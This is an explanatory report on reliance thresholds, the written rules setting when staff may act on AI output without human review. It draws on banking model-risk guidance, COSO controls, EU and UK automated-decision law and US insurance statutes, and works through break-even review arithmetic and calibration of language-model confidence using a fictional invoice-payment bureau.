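# AI reliance thresholds: deciding and recording when staff may act on model output without human review

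## What a reliance threshold is and where the idea comes from

A reliance threshold is an organisation's written rule stating when staff may act on the output of an AI system without a person checking it first. An organisation needs one when it gives AI work that its staff used to do by hand, such as sorting insurance claims or matching payments to orders. Checking every output uses up much of the time the system saves, while checking none leaves the organisation or its customers with whatever errors the system makes. The threshold sets a point between the two, and because it is in writing, managers, auditors and courts can later compare it with what staff did.

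The idea of a reliance threshold comes from the rules banks use to decide how far to trust their statistical models and the controls companies use to show that their accounts are sound. The name is more recent and appears in *GenAI Reliance*, which the accounting firm Forvis Mazars published in September 2026 to advise mid-sized companies on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code). Forvis Mazars keeps a human sign-off in all three of its tiers of use, so its thresholds mark how much review an output needs. It is harder to decide when someone may act on an output without any review.

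### The invoice bureau

A fictional bureau pays supplier invoices for its clients. It handles 10,000 invoices a month, and an AI system recommends "pay" or "hold" for each one. Having a person review an invoice costs the bureau $4. A wrong payment costs the client $400 on average. These figures are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

Reviewing every invoice would cost the bureau $40,000 a month. A hundred wrong payments would cost the same amount, but the clients would bear that loss, at least until one of them made a claim. If the bureau considered only its own costs, it would therefore review too little.

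### Three forms of threshold

The bureau could write a rule for a whole class of uses. For example, staff might pay invoices without review when the client has used the supplier for years, but review every invoice with new bank details. Such a rule depends on the kind of decision and what an error would cost, not on the system's confidence about a particular invoice.

A case-level threshold works within a class. Some invoices go to a reviewer and others go through without review, depending on a feature of the individual case, such as the sum at stake or the system's confidence score for its answer. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026) gives an example from bookkeeping. COSO, the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission, is a private body whose internal control framework many US companies use. In the example, an AI agent reconciles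 accounts and posts an entry automatically only if its confidence in the match exceeds a validated threshold and the entry breaks no policy. Everything else goes into a queue for a person, with enough context to judge it.

The last form is a condition for changing the amount of review over time. The bureau might start by reviewing all 10,000 invoices and move to a random sample once reviewers have found few enough errors for long enough. A sensible condition also includes the result that would bring back full review.

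One of these thresholds doesn't replace the others, though it is easy to assume that it does. For example, "Scores above 95% need no review" is a case-level threshold. It doesn't establish whether staff should ever pay invoices without review, or whether anyone tested the system before choosing 95%.

### When the review happens

A person who reviews an invoice before payment can stop the money from leaving, while a later reviewer can only try to get it back, though reviewing past payments may also expose a pattern of errors in time to protect later ones. If nobody reviews invoices at all, the bureau learns of a mistake when a client or supplier complains. For the purposes of a reliance threshold, staff have relied on the system if the money goes out before anyone has checked the invoice, even if someone samples paid invoices the following week.

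Organisations often say they have "a human in the loop", but authorities use the phrase differently, so it doesn't settle which of these arrangements they mean. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, published a framework on AI for its examiners in November 2026. According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework generally uses "human-in-the-loop" to mean review and approval before anyone uses an output or carries out an action. It uses "human-on-the-loop" for active monitoring by someone with the authority and practical ability to intervene. COSO, by contrast, applies "human-in-the-loop" to everything from redoing all of the AI system's work to sampling exceptions according to risk.

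Reviewing every invoice before payment costs the bureau $40,000 a month. Checking 200 invoices after payment costs $800 but leaves 9,800 payments unreviewed. The bureau could use COSO's terms to describe both arrangements in the same words, so a written threshold has to state whether the review comes before or after the action and how many cases it covers.

A person can review model output before it is acted on and still provide no meaningful oversight. According to National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"*, the OCC warns examiners that a reviewer needs the expertise, information, authority and capacity to reject or halt what the system proposes, and that merely clicking an approval button will not necessarily count as meaningful oversight. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights reached a similar view in September 2026. Crick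 (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, quotes its finding that the "mere presence" of a person is not enough, and adds that the reviewer must be able to act on an independent judgement in the time available. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that extended use of AI wears down the skills a reviewer needs, which would make an initially effective reviewer less effective over time. Theirs is a position paper, and each workplace would need to measure how often its own reviewers catch errors.

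### Bank model risk management

Banks had to decide how far to rely on model output well before generative AI, because they use statistical models to price loans, value securities and flag suspicious payments. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued joint guidance on the risks of such models, usually called SR 11-7. An opinion article in American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, traces the guidance to the 2008 financial crisis. Before the crisis, institutions had relied on complex models that underestimated how closely losses would move together under extreme stress, and too few independent people had challenged the results.

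SR 11-7 tied trust in a model to evidence about it. *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, compares SR 11-7 with its successor. By its account, validation under SR 11-7 had three parts: assessing the model's design, comparing its outputs with what then happened, and continued monitoring. Regulators also wanted "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people with the incentives, competence and influence to get a model changed. The guidance also covered override analysis, the study of cases in which staff set the model's answer aside. This is closely relevant to reliance, because an organisation that knows how often its reviewers overrule a system, and how often they are right to, has some idea of what would happen if they stopped reviewing its output.

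On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which is shorter and looser. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets, compared with $1 billion in the old guidance. They state that a bank will not face supervisory criticism merely for departing from the guidance, but they may still act against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk.

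SR 26-2 keeps much of the older thinking. Validation generally comes before a model's first use. If an urgent need means using the model sooner, sound practice includes limiting its use or monitoring it more closely. The Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies also refer to performance thresholds, and persistent results outside them may be a reason to adjust or rebuild the model. An organisation needs performance thresholds to test the model and reliance thresholds to instruct staff because, as the agencies observe, a sound model with accurate outputs can still carry high risk if people misuse it.

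A footnote, however, excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance because the agencies consider both novel and rapidly changing. (Agentic systems carry out multi-step tasks with little human input.) Traditional statistical models and other kinds of AI are still covered. For the excluded systems, the agencies refer each bank to its own risk management and governance practices. Suppose the invoice bureau were a department of a large bank. SR 26-2 would be relevant if a conventional statistical classifier scored its invoices, but not if a language model read each invoice and wrote "pay", even though the decision and the $400 loss would be the same.

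Banks therefore have no joint guidance from these agencies on how thoroughly to validate a generative system before staff act on its output, who should challenge it, or what results should bring back human review. SR 11-7 itself never stated when a person could stop checking, and even the American Banker article, which criticizes the gap, accepts that applying the old guidance rigidly to language models was slowing careful deployment. But the guidance gave banks and examiners a common reference for arguing over whether a given degree of trust was reasonable, and they no longer have that reference for generative AI.

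Regulators have since filled part of the gap with guidance for examiners. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change, the OCC said the agencies planned to request information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. On 4 November, the OCC (2026) issued its examiner framework for "super intelligence", a term from a recent executive order that includes what US law had called artificial intelligence. The framework applies mainly to generative and agentic systems, and its overarching principle is that controls could tighten as the consequences of failure grow. The OCC prepared the document with the help of AI and notes that a human reviewed, edited and approved the content, a small example of review before action. But the framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC tells examiners that it does not expect banks to assess themselves against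 it, as National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* points out.

Examiners were asking about reliance before the framework appeared. By June 2026, they were questioning banks about human oversight of AI in routine examinations, according to CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. By October, the questions had become more pointed. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reports that regulators were asking whether humans remain involved in key decisions and how banks monitor and approve what agents do. Both reports rest on unnamed sources. State agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, have their own set of questions and risk tiers from their umbrella group, as Pape (2026) describes in *State bank examiners get a playbook for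 inspecting AI*. A bank may therefore have to defend its reliance threshold to an examiner without a federal standard for banks that defines a good one.

Forvis Mazars presents SR 11-7 as the precedent for reliance thresholds and writes as though it still applied to banks, but it had been replaced about five months before the firm published. The replacement excludes generative AI, the firm's subject, so the error matters to anyone who follows the reference.

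### Internal control over financial reporting

Accountants faced the same problem in financial reporting. Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 US law, requires the management of public companies to assess their internal control over financial reporting, meaning the checks that keep serious errors out of the accounts. Many of these checks depend on software. If a manager approves a month's payments by reading a system-generated list of exceptions, the approval is only as reliable as the list, and an auditor will want to know why management trusts it. Forvis Mazars cites this practice as a forerunner, together with SOC reports, in which an independent accountant examines the controls of a firm that provides services to others. The invoice bureau is such a firm, so its clients' auditors may also be interested in its threshold.

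COSO released its guidance on generative AI, which adapts its 2013 framework to the technology, on 23 February 2026 (KPMG, *COSO releases GenAI roadmap*, 2026). Because generative AI can be confidently wrong, COSO concludes that controls should treat its outputs as "claims requiring validation". The amount of human corroboration should be proportionate to the risk. When choosing controls, an organisation should consider the effect of an error, how fast the harm could spread and how hard the error would be to detect.

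COSO also has a working definition of "AI reliance", for financial reporting only: management depends on an AI system's output as part of its evidence that a control is well designed or works. In COSO's example of reliance, AI matches journal entries to supporting documents, and management approves the posting after looking only at the AI output. In its example of non-reliance, AI suggests the matches, but the person responsible for the control redoes all or a sample of them and documents the review. When management relies on AI, the company must meet the full standard of evidence for financial reporting, including a record of the prompt, the configuration and the model version.

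This definition depends on where management's evidence comes from, which is a fair question for an auditor but a different one from whether staff may act unchecked. COSO counts it as reliance when a person approves the posting after seeing only the AI system's own answer. It does not count a case where someone redoes a sample, even though entries outside the sample may go through with no individual check. An organisation that borrowed the definition for its reliance threshold could therefore record "no reliance" for a process in which most outputs took effect unreviewed.

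COSO's guidance on changing thresholds is more useful here. It lists "threshold creep", which leads to over-automation, among the risks of automated transaction processing. It recommends ordinary accounting controls: several people approve any change to the limit, someone samples the results afterwards, and the people who can alter the settings are not the ones who review the outputs. COSO also suggests keeping a register of thresholds. However, it gives no figure for an adequate confidence score and no method for working one out, so its bookkeeping example depends largely on how the reader interprets "validated".

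### The four elements of negligence

Neither the bank guidance nor COSO's guidance settles who bears the loss when an unreviewed output proves wrong. In common-law countries, that may depend on negligence law and any contract between the parties. A claimant in negligence must establish that the defendant owed them a duty of care (duty), fell below the standard of care the law requires in the circumstances (breach), and thereby caused (causation) harm of a kind the law compensates (damage). If a client sued the invoice bureau over a wrong payment, the reliance threshold would bear most directly on breach, because the client would have to show that paying without review was careless.

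## Deciding which kinds of decision may go unreviewed

The bureau should decide which kinds of payment may go out unchecked before it sets any limit on scores or sums. It should list every use of AI, name the action each output leads to, and then ask how bad an error would be, who would bear it, whether anyone could undo it, and whether anyone would notice in time.

### Listing uses and naming actions

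A list of the systems an organisation has bought is a poor starting point, because it misses tools that staff adopt on their own. Forvis Mazars recommends an inventory across finance, operations, sales and customer functions, with particular attention to tools that people adopted to save time and that now inform consequential decisions. The firm also suggests looking for places where review steps have shrunk or disappeared since a tool arrived. At the invoice bureau, a clerk might have started pasting suppliers' emails into a chatbot to ask whether a change of bank details looks genuine, which no purchasing record would show.

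AI agents also need entries. In October 2026 the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, suggested that organisations register each agent to an owner and give it a set purpose and set permissions, according to Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026).

Each use is listed with the action that follows if staff accept the output. When the bureau's system recommends "pay", money leaves a client's account, and when it recommends "hold", a supplier waits. When the chatbot answers "genuine", the clerk changes the account number on file, and every later payment to that supplier goes to the new account. This last action could do the most damage, although the chatbot may look like the most trivial tool in the office.

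### The four questions

The bureau should write down the worst plausible loss from a wrong payment as well as the $400 average cost. A wrongly held invoice costs the bureau almost nothing, but the supplier may struggle to pay wages. The supplier has no contract with the bureau and no say in how the bureau uses AI.

If the bureau pays an established supplier twice, it can deduct the excess from the next invoice, but it will probably never recover money it has sent to a fraudster. Some errors are also harder to notice than others. A supplier whose invoice is on hold will telephone within weeks, while one that has been overpaid has little reason to call, so overpayments may continue until an audit.

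None of the published schemes discussed below has a formula for combining the answers. Averaging them would be a mistake, since detecting an error quickly helps little if the money can't be recovered. A cautious rule is to let an action go unreviewed only if every answer is tolerable. Sometimes the organisation can improve an answer by changing the action. For example, if the bureau released payments a day after the system approved them, staff could still stop a suspicious batch.

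Given these answers, the bureau might let staff pay long-standing suppliers without review if their bank details haven't changed, but require review before anyone changes an account number. It might let holds take effect immediately and have a person review each one within two days, before the delay does much harm.

### Why the action is the unit to classify

Rating each kind of decision separately takes more work than rating each tool once, but a single rating for the bureau's system would put "pay" and "hold" under one rule, although different people bear the errors. US state laws on health insurance draw a similar distinction. Since July 2026, insurers in Iowa may use AI for the initial review of a request to cover treatment, but may not use it as the sole basis for denying, delaying or downgrading a request on grounds of medical necessity (National Law Review, *Additional States Continue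 Legislative Trend with New Laws*, 2026). An insurer that gave its software a single rating would either pay people to check approvals that this restriction doesn't cover or break the law on denials.

A single rating is even less useful for agents, since one agent may read email, update a database and send money. According to Legal 500, the ICO expects approval thresholds to be proportionate to the risk of what an agent can do with personal data, and it mentions human approval for high-risk actions as an emerging approach.

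An organisation can classify the consequences of a wrong decision before it chooses a tool, because a wrong payment harms the client equally whichever system recommended it. It still has to test each system's error rate before it drops review, because two systems that recommend the same payment can have very different error rates, and a vendor can replace the underlying model overnight.

### Four published schemes

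Forvis Mazars proposes three tiers. In the lowest, AI drafts or summarises, and a person edits and signs off. In the middle, the output informs a financial, contractual or customer decision, and a structured review must come before anyone acts. In the top, the output directly influences a regulated, financial or material business determination, and the firm adds a full audit trail and validation standards. Financial decisions appear in both upper tiers, so it is unclear where an ordinary supplier payment belongs. None of the tiers would let the bureau exempt anything from review.

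Under the State of Oregon's June 2026 policy, *Human in the loop documentation*, sampling "may constitute sufficient human review" for repetitive processes, such as using AI to read scanned text. This allowance appears in an example of low-risk internal work that affects nobody's rights, and the state expects more detailed review requirements for higher-risk uses. As in COSO's bookkeeping example, whatever falls outside the sample may go unchecked.

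CDDO's *Governing AI-Enabled Public Services at Scale* (2026), a reference model for the UK public sector, sets a minimum accuracy on test cases for each of four risk bands: 70% for internal lookups (R1), 85% for drafting assistants (R2), 92% for benefits triage (R3) and 95% for decisions with legal or safety consequences (R4). A service must reach its minimum to operate at all, so these figures don't show when people may stop checking. A system that only just met the R4 minimum could get 500 of the bureau's 10,000 monthly invoices wrong.

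In its guidance for regulators, New Zealand's Ministry for Regulation says only authorised people should make decisions that affect rights, obligations or public trust. It considers AI most appropriate for lower-risk functions that don't require a statutory decision or a judgement about whether a person or business is suitable. Its examples include triaging applications by risk and checking them for missing information.

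| Scheme | How it divides uses | Position on review | What it leaves to judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forvis Mazars | Three tiers, by how far output influences a decision | A person reviews or signs off in every tier | Which tier a financial decision belongs in; how thorough a review must be |
| State of Oregon | Low-risk uses and uses flagged as higher-risk | Sampling may be enough for repetitive batch work | The size of the sample; which work counts as repetitive |
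| CDDO | Four bands, by consequence | Override and shutdown routes in every band; a human in the loop among the R3 controls | Whether a person must check each output, and when |
| Ministry for Regulation | Decisions on rights, obligations or public trust, and lower-risk functions | Authorised people make the former | Whether anyone must check lower-risk outputs; when triage itself affects rights |

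CDDO and the Ministry for Regulation appear to disagree about triage, which is high-risk in the British model and lower-risk in the New Zealand guidance. Both ratings could be right. An error may delay an applicant by only a few days if triage just determines which officer opens a file first, but it could lead to someone losing their home if low-priority benefit claims wait for months. An organisation therefore has to look at what happens to low-priority cases.

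In Australia, the Digital Transformation Agency's *Internal review and next steps* requires legal review of any government AI use that scores medium or high on an initial risk assessment. Other organisations would benefit from adopting this step, because an internal threshold cannot override a legal ban on unreviewed decisions.

### Solely automated decisions in the EU and UK

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on people. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person has a right to obtain human intervention and contest the decision.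 Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity.

A decision may still fall under Article 22 even if a person reviews it. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) quotes guidelines in which European data protection authorities said human involvement must be "not a token review". A reviewer who approves every score would fail that test.

The EU's highest court, the CJEU, extended the rule to some scores that people use to make decisions. *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, concerned a woman who was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave the lender negative information about her. SCHUFA maintained that its customers made the decisions. But according to the German court that referred the case, banks refused loan applications in almost all cases where the applicant had a low score. The CJEU held that producing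 the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency could avoid Article 22 by describing its score as mere preparation, while the lender generally couldn't explain how the score had been calculated. A company that sells recommendations therefore can't assume that human involvement by its customer takes its product outside the rule.

The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not the person objects. Rijo notes that the European Commission has tried to change that reading, but the prohibition still stands in December 2026. In October, member states had agreed only on their negotiating position for wider GDPR reform, and talks could not proceed until the European Parliament agreed on its own, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

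The UK has loosened its version, and since 5 February 2026 has generally permitted significant automated decisions subject to safeguards, with tighter limits on the use of sensitive data. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* quotes the ICO describing the change as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". A UK organisation can therefore leave more decisions unreviewed than an EU one, but it must know which of them count as automated so that it can provide the safeguards.

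A UK decision counts as solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". Under the regulator's draft guidance, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), involvement is meaningful only if the reviewer has the training to understand the system and the authority to change the outcome, takes the relevant data into account, and acts before the decision applies to the person. Each decision must meet this test, so ad hoc spot checks aren't enough. If an organisation used Oregon's sampling for significant decisions about people in the UK, the decisions outside the sample would still be solely automated. Designing the system doesn't count as involvement in its decisions either. The ICO does accept that a manager is meaningfully involved when they review an employee's clocking-in data and then decide whether to issue a warning.

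These tests are provisional. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and a statutory code is not due to take effect until 2027, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*. In mid-November, ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. ICO's draft *ADM impact assessment* (2026) reports evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

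These rules protect individuals, so they could apply to the invoice bureau if any of its suppliers are sole traders, even though most are companies. The ICO gives freezing someone's bank account over suspected fraud as an example of a decision that can be significant. A long hold on a sole trader's largest invoice could have a similar effect.

### The EU AI Act's oversight duties

Under the EU AI Act, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Organisations that use these systems must ensure that the people overseeing them have the necessary competence, as Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes. These duties do not generally require a person to check every output before anyone acts on it.

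They also don't apply yet. An amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, credit assessment and the pricing of life and health insurance, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) confirms that the new dates apply to organisations using the systems as well as to providers. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the dates are fixed, so companies should not plan on another extension. A system already on the market when the duties begin will generally be covered only if its design later changes significantly.

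Article 22 of the GDPR already applies, so a lender whose system refuses credit automatically needs one of its exceptions now, even though the AI Act's duties for the same system are a year away.

### Insurance denials in US states

In the US, the clearest bars on unreviewed decisions are state laws on health insurance. Cooley's *Will AI Be Your New Doctor?* (2025) lists six states that, by August 2025, required a qualified health professional to review a denial: Arizona, California, Indiana, Maryland, Nebraska and North Dakota. Becker's *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026) reports that seven states passed laws limiting insurers' use of AI that year. The laws in Alabama, Iowa and Washington are already in effect, and those in Colorado, Georgia and Utah take effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's law takes effect in 2028 and covers "downcoding", in which an insurer changes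 a claim to a cheaper billing code.

The states require different degrees of human control. In Alabama, AI may not make a coverage decision alone. A stricter Arizona law, which took effect on 1 July 2026, says an insurer's medical director must individually review each denial that involves medical necessity, exercise independent medical judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation (Arizona Legislature, 2025). In Washington, only a licensed physician or other health professional may deny a request for lack of medical necessity. According to National Law Review, that person must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances.

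KFF Health News reports that states have continued to pass these laws despite an executive order in which President Trump criticised "excessive State regulation" of AI. An insurer operating in several states could write a separate rule for each one, or it could have a clinician decide every medical-necessity denial and allow only approvals to go unreviewed. California's rules on automated decisions, which are not confined to insurance, begin to apply on 1 January 2027.

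### Hard cases

Temporarily suspending a driver's account may need human review even though the company can restore the account in moments. Uber suspended drivers automatically when it suspected fraud or their customer ratings were too low, and it permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low. In October 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined the company almost €825 million for these automated decisions and for telling drivers too little about them, according to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling.

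The suspended drivers lost their Uber income until they regained access. When an organisation asks whether it can undo an action, it therefore has to consider the consequences too. It also has to count everyone the system could affect before somebody intervenes. Suppose a software update made the bureau's system hold every invoice that used a common format. Staff could release each one with a click, but 2,000 suppliers might be waiting by the time anyone noticed. The bureau could still let holds take effect unreviewed if the system stopped and alerted a manager whenever the day's total reached twice the usual number. That would contain a mass error, but it would not count as human involvement in each decision. The ICO adds that similar decisions made at scale may be significant for only some of the people affected. Unless an organisation can reliably tell who they are, it should apply the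 safeguards to everyone.

A rare but catastrophic error is hard to classify because the organisation may never have seen one. The bureau's $400 average comes from past mistakes, so it would not include a $2 million payment to a fraudster until one happened. If such a payment occurs once in 100,000 invoices, or about every ten months, a three-month trial would have roughly a 74% chance of missing it. A monthly sample of 200 paid invoices would have a 2% chance of including it in the month it occurred, and by then the money would be gone.

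The bureau should therefore classify a payment by its worst plausible outcome as well as its average cost. Taken too far, this would put everything under review, since people can imagine almost any action leading to disaster. The bureau can limit review by asking how the disaster would happen. A large fraud needs a large payment and usually an unfamiliar account, so staff could review those payments and let routine ones through. Even then, a reviewer who sees thousands of genuine invoices may miss the false one. Calling the supplier on a number already on file, or capping the system's daily payments, may give better protection than human review.

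A summary may need a threshold even when a person makes the decision afterwards. Forvis Mazars puts summaries in its lowest tier because it assumes someone edits them and signs them off. CDDO separates low-stakes summaries (R1) from summaries of meetings that affect decisions (R2), but places even the latter a band below benefits triage. If a bureau manager deciding whether to release a disputed $50,000 payment reads only an AI summary of the correspondence, and the summary omits an email in which the client withdrew its approval, the manager cannot tell from the summary that anything is missing.

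In the SCHUFA ruling, the CJEU refused to treat a score as mere preparation when it largely determined what the lender did. That case concerned a numerical score passed from one company to another, but a court might reason similarly about a summary that ends in a recommendation, if the decision-maker almost always followed it. To classify the summary, the bureau can ask whether the manager will go back to the correspondence before deciding. If so, the summary is an aid to reading. Otherwise staff are relying on unreviewed output, and the summary belongs in the same class as the $50,000 payment.

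## Setting the threshold for individual cases

The bureau's class rules determine which payments always need review. For the rest, the bureau can decide whether to review each invoice by comparing the cost of a review with the loss the review is likely to prevent.

### The break-even rule

Let p be the chance that a "pay" recommendation is wrong, L the loss if the money goes out, c the cost of a review, and r the catch rate, the share of the system's errors that reviewers find and correct. If nobody reviews the invoice, the expected loss is p × L. If somebody does, the bureau pays c, and the errors the reviewer misses still cause an expected loss of (1 − r) × p × L. Review is therefore cheaper when

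p × r × L > c

The break-even error rate is c ÷ (r × L), where c is the cost of a review, r is the share of errors that reviewers catch, and L is the loss from an error. For illustration, if a review costs $4 and an error costs $400, the break-even rate is 1% when reviewers catch every error and 1.43% when they catch 70%.

L should include losses to clients and suppliers as well as the bureau's own. The rule also leaves out the cost of correct payments that reviewers sometimes stop. If they stopped 2% of correct payments, at $50 each, every review would cost about $1 more and the break-even rate would rise from 1.43% to about 1.8%.

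### When reviewers are poor

The rule justifies less review when reviewers catch fewer errors. If they caught only 10% of errors, the break-even rate would be 10%, and the bureau would stop reviewing even invoices with an 8% error rate, although those invoices would be as dangerous as before.

This happens because the rule compares only two options, paying after the current review and paying without review. At an 8% error rate, an unreviewed invoice has an expected loss of $32. A $4 review that catches 70% of errors reduces the total cost to $13.60, and a $6 review that caught 90% would reduce it to $9.20. If returning the invoice to the client for approval cost less than $9.20, and the client caught nearly every error, the bureau would do better to return it than to act on the system's recommendation.

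An invoice can therefore not qualify for review either because the system is rarely wrong or because reviewers rarely catch its errors. Paying without review is justified only if the expected loss, p × L, is low. If the expected loss is high but reviewers catch few errors, that is a reason to change the review or withhold the payment.

### The rule applied to 10,000 invoices

Suppose the system recommends "pay" for all 10,000 invoices, and the bureau can sort them into two groups beforehand. The first group contains 8,000 routine invoices with an error rate of 0.5%. The second contains 2,000 riskier invoices, from new suppliers or with unusual features, with an error rate of 8%. Each review costs $4 and prevents an expected loss of $1.40 on a routine invoice or $22.40 on a risky one.

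| Policy | Wrong payments sent each month | Cost of review | Loss from wrong payments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 200 | $0 | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| Review all 10,000 | 60 | $40,000 | $24,000 | $64,000 |
| Review only the risky 2,000 | 88 | $8,000 | $35,200 | $43,200 |

If the bureau knew only its average error rate of 2%, which is above the break-even rate, it would review every invoice and spend $20,800 a month more than necessary. Relying on an average can also lead to too little review, if the overall rate is low but a small group of invoices is often wrong.

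The cheapest policy lets through 28 more wrong payments a month than full review, saving the bureau $32,000 but losing its clients another $11,200. A threshold that minimizes total cost may therefore leave clients worse off, though the bureau could reimburse them for wrong payments or share the saving through lower fees.

### A cap on invoice value

The $400 loss is an average, and some invoices are much larger. At an error rate of 0.5% and a catch rate of 70%, review saves more than it costs once the possible loss exceeds $4 ÷ (0.005 × 0.7), or about $1,143. The bureau therefore adds a cap and sends any routine invoice above $1,143 to a reviewer.

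This figure assumes that a wrong payment loses the whole sum. If the bureau usually recovered half, the cap could be about $2,286. The figure also assumes that the system is as reliable on large invoices as on small ones. Fraudsters have more reason to forge large ones, and if the error rate rises with value, the cap should be lower. A fraudster who learned the cap could submit several invoices just below it, so the bureau should also apply a limit to each supplier's monthly total.

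The US government has used a similar rule for its own bills. The U.S. Congress (1964) allowed agencies to use statistical sampling to check vouchers (requests for payment) for less than $100, and by 2003 the ceiling was $2,500. GAO's *Payment Processing* (2003), a letter from the federal audit office, explains how to decide whether to use sampling below that ceiling. An agency compares the cost of examining every voucher with the cost of examining a sample plus the projected losses from errors in the rest. Sampling saves money at or below the "tolerable error rate", which plays the same role as the bureau's break-even rate.

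In the letter, GAO responded to a request from the Defense Finance and Accounting Service, which processed about 78,000 contract payment vouchers a month and wanted to sample certain vouchers worth up to $500,000. The agency projected savings of $4.2 million a year. GAO refused the request because the agency had not shown how it chose its sample sizes, so nobody could extend its results to the other vouchers, and because it had counted only the first error on each voucher. GAO also observed that the agency seemed to have based the proposed threshold on the number of available staff rather than on an acceptable level of risk and error. An organisation makes the same mistake if it decides how many reviewers it can afford and then sets a threshold to match.

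### Turning a confidence score into a cut-off

Sorting invoices into two groups is crude. If the system gives each invoice a confidence score, the bureau may be able to estimate p for each one. This works directly only if the scores are calibrated, which means that of the invoices scored 95%, about 95% are right. Then p is 1 minus the score, and the bureau should review any invoice that scores below 1 − c ÷ (r × L). The cut-off depends heavily on the loss:

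| Loss from a wrong payment | Break-even error rate | Score needed to skip review |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 5.71% | 94.29% |
| $400 | 1.43% | 98.57% |
| $1,143 | 0.50% | 99.50% |
| $10,000 | 0.057% | 99.943% |

With these costs, the rule "Scores above 95% need no review" suits losses of up to about $114.

To test calibration, the bureau takes invoices whose correct treatment it knows, groups them into bands by score, and compares the average score in each band with the share the model got right. Researchers often summarize the result as the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands, weighted by the number of cases in each. Another common measure, the Brier score, averages the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better for both. The bureau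 should still check the individual bands, because a good average can hide a large gap near its 98.57% threshold.

The correct treatment of a test invoice is hard to establish because ordinary reviewers miss some errors. Unless the bureau corrects for those misses, the reviewers' results will make the system look safer than it is. Suppose 2,000 test invoices have an average score of 99.5%, which implies about 10 errors, and reviewers find 21. The scores are too high, but the error rate of 1.05% still appears to be below break-even. If those reviewers catch only 70% of errors, however, the true number is about 30, or 1.5%, and the invoices should go to review.

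Calibration alone is also not enough. The bureau's system is right 98% of the time overall, so a score of 98% on every invoice would be perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which ones to review. A useful score must rank wrong recommendations below right ones. Researchers usually measure this with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right recommendation has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

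### Evidence on language models' stated confidence

Many organisations will get their scores by asking a language model to state its confidence as a percentage. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model's internal probabilities are often unavailable for commercial systems, and that comparing repeated answers to the same question requires several runs. A stated percentage is easy to get, but recent studies give little reason to take it literally.

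*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, but they were right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on difficult tasks and underconfident on some easy ones. In one test, models guessed a person's age at death and estimated the chance that the guess was close. On the hardest version, their estimates averaged 34.2%, when the true chance was 9.6%. A correction to stated confidence that an organisation works out on easy cases may therefore fail on hard ones.

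Calibration also varies widely between models. ConfidenceBench tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions. The two best-calibrated, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, had Brier scores of 0.103, close to a human volunteer's 0.105. Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the score a model would get by guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, was one of Google's newer models, so ffrench-Constant and colleagues warn against assuming that an upgrade improves calibration.

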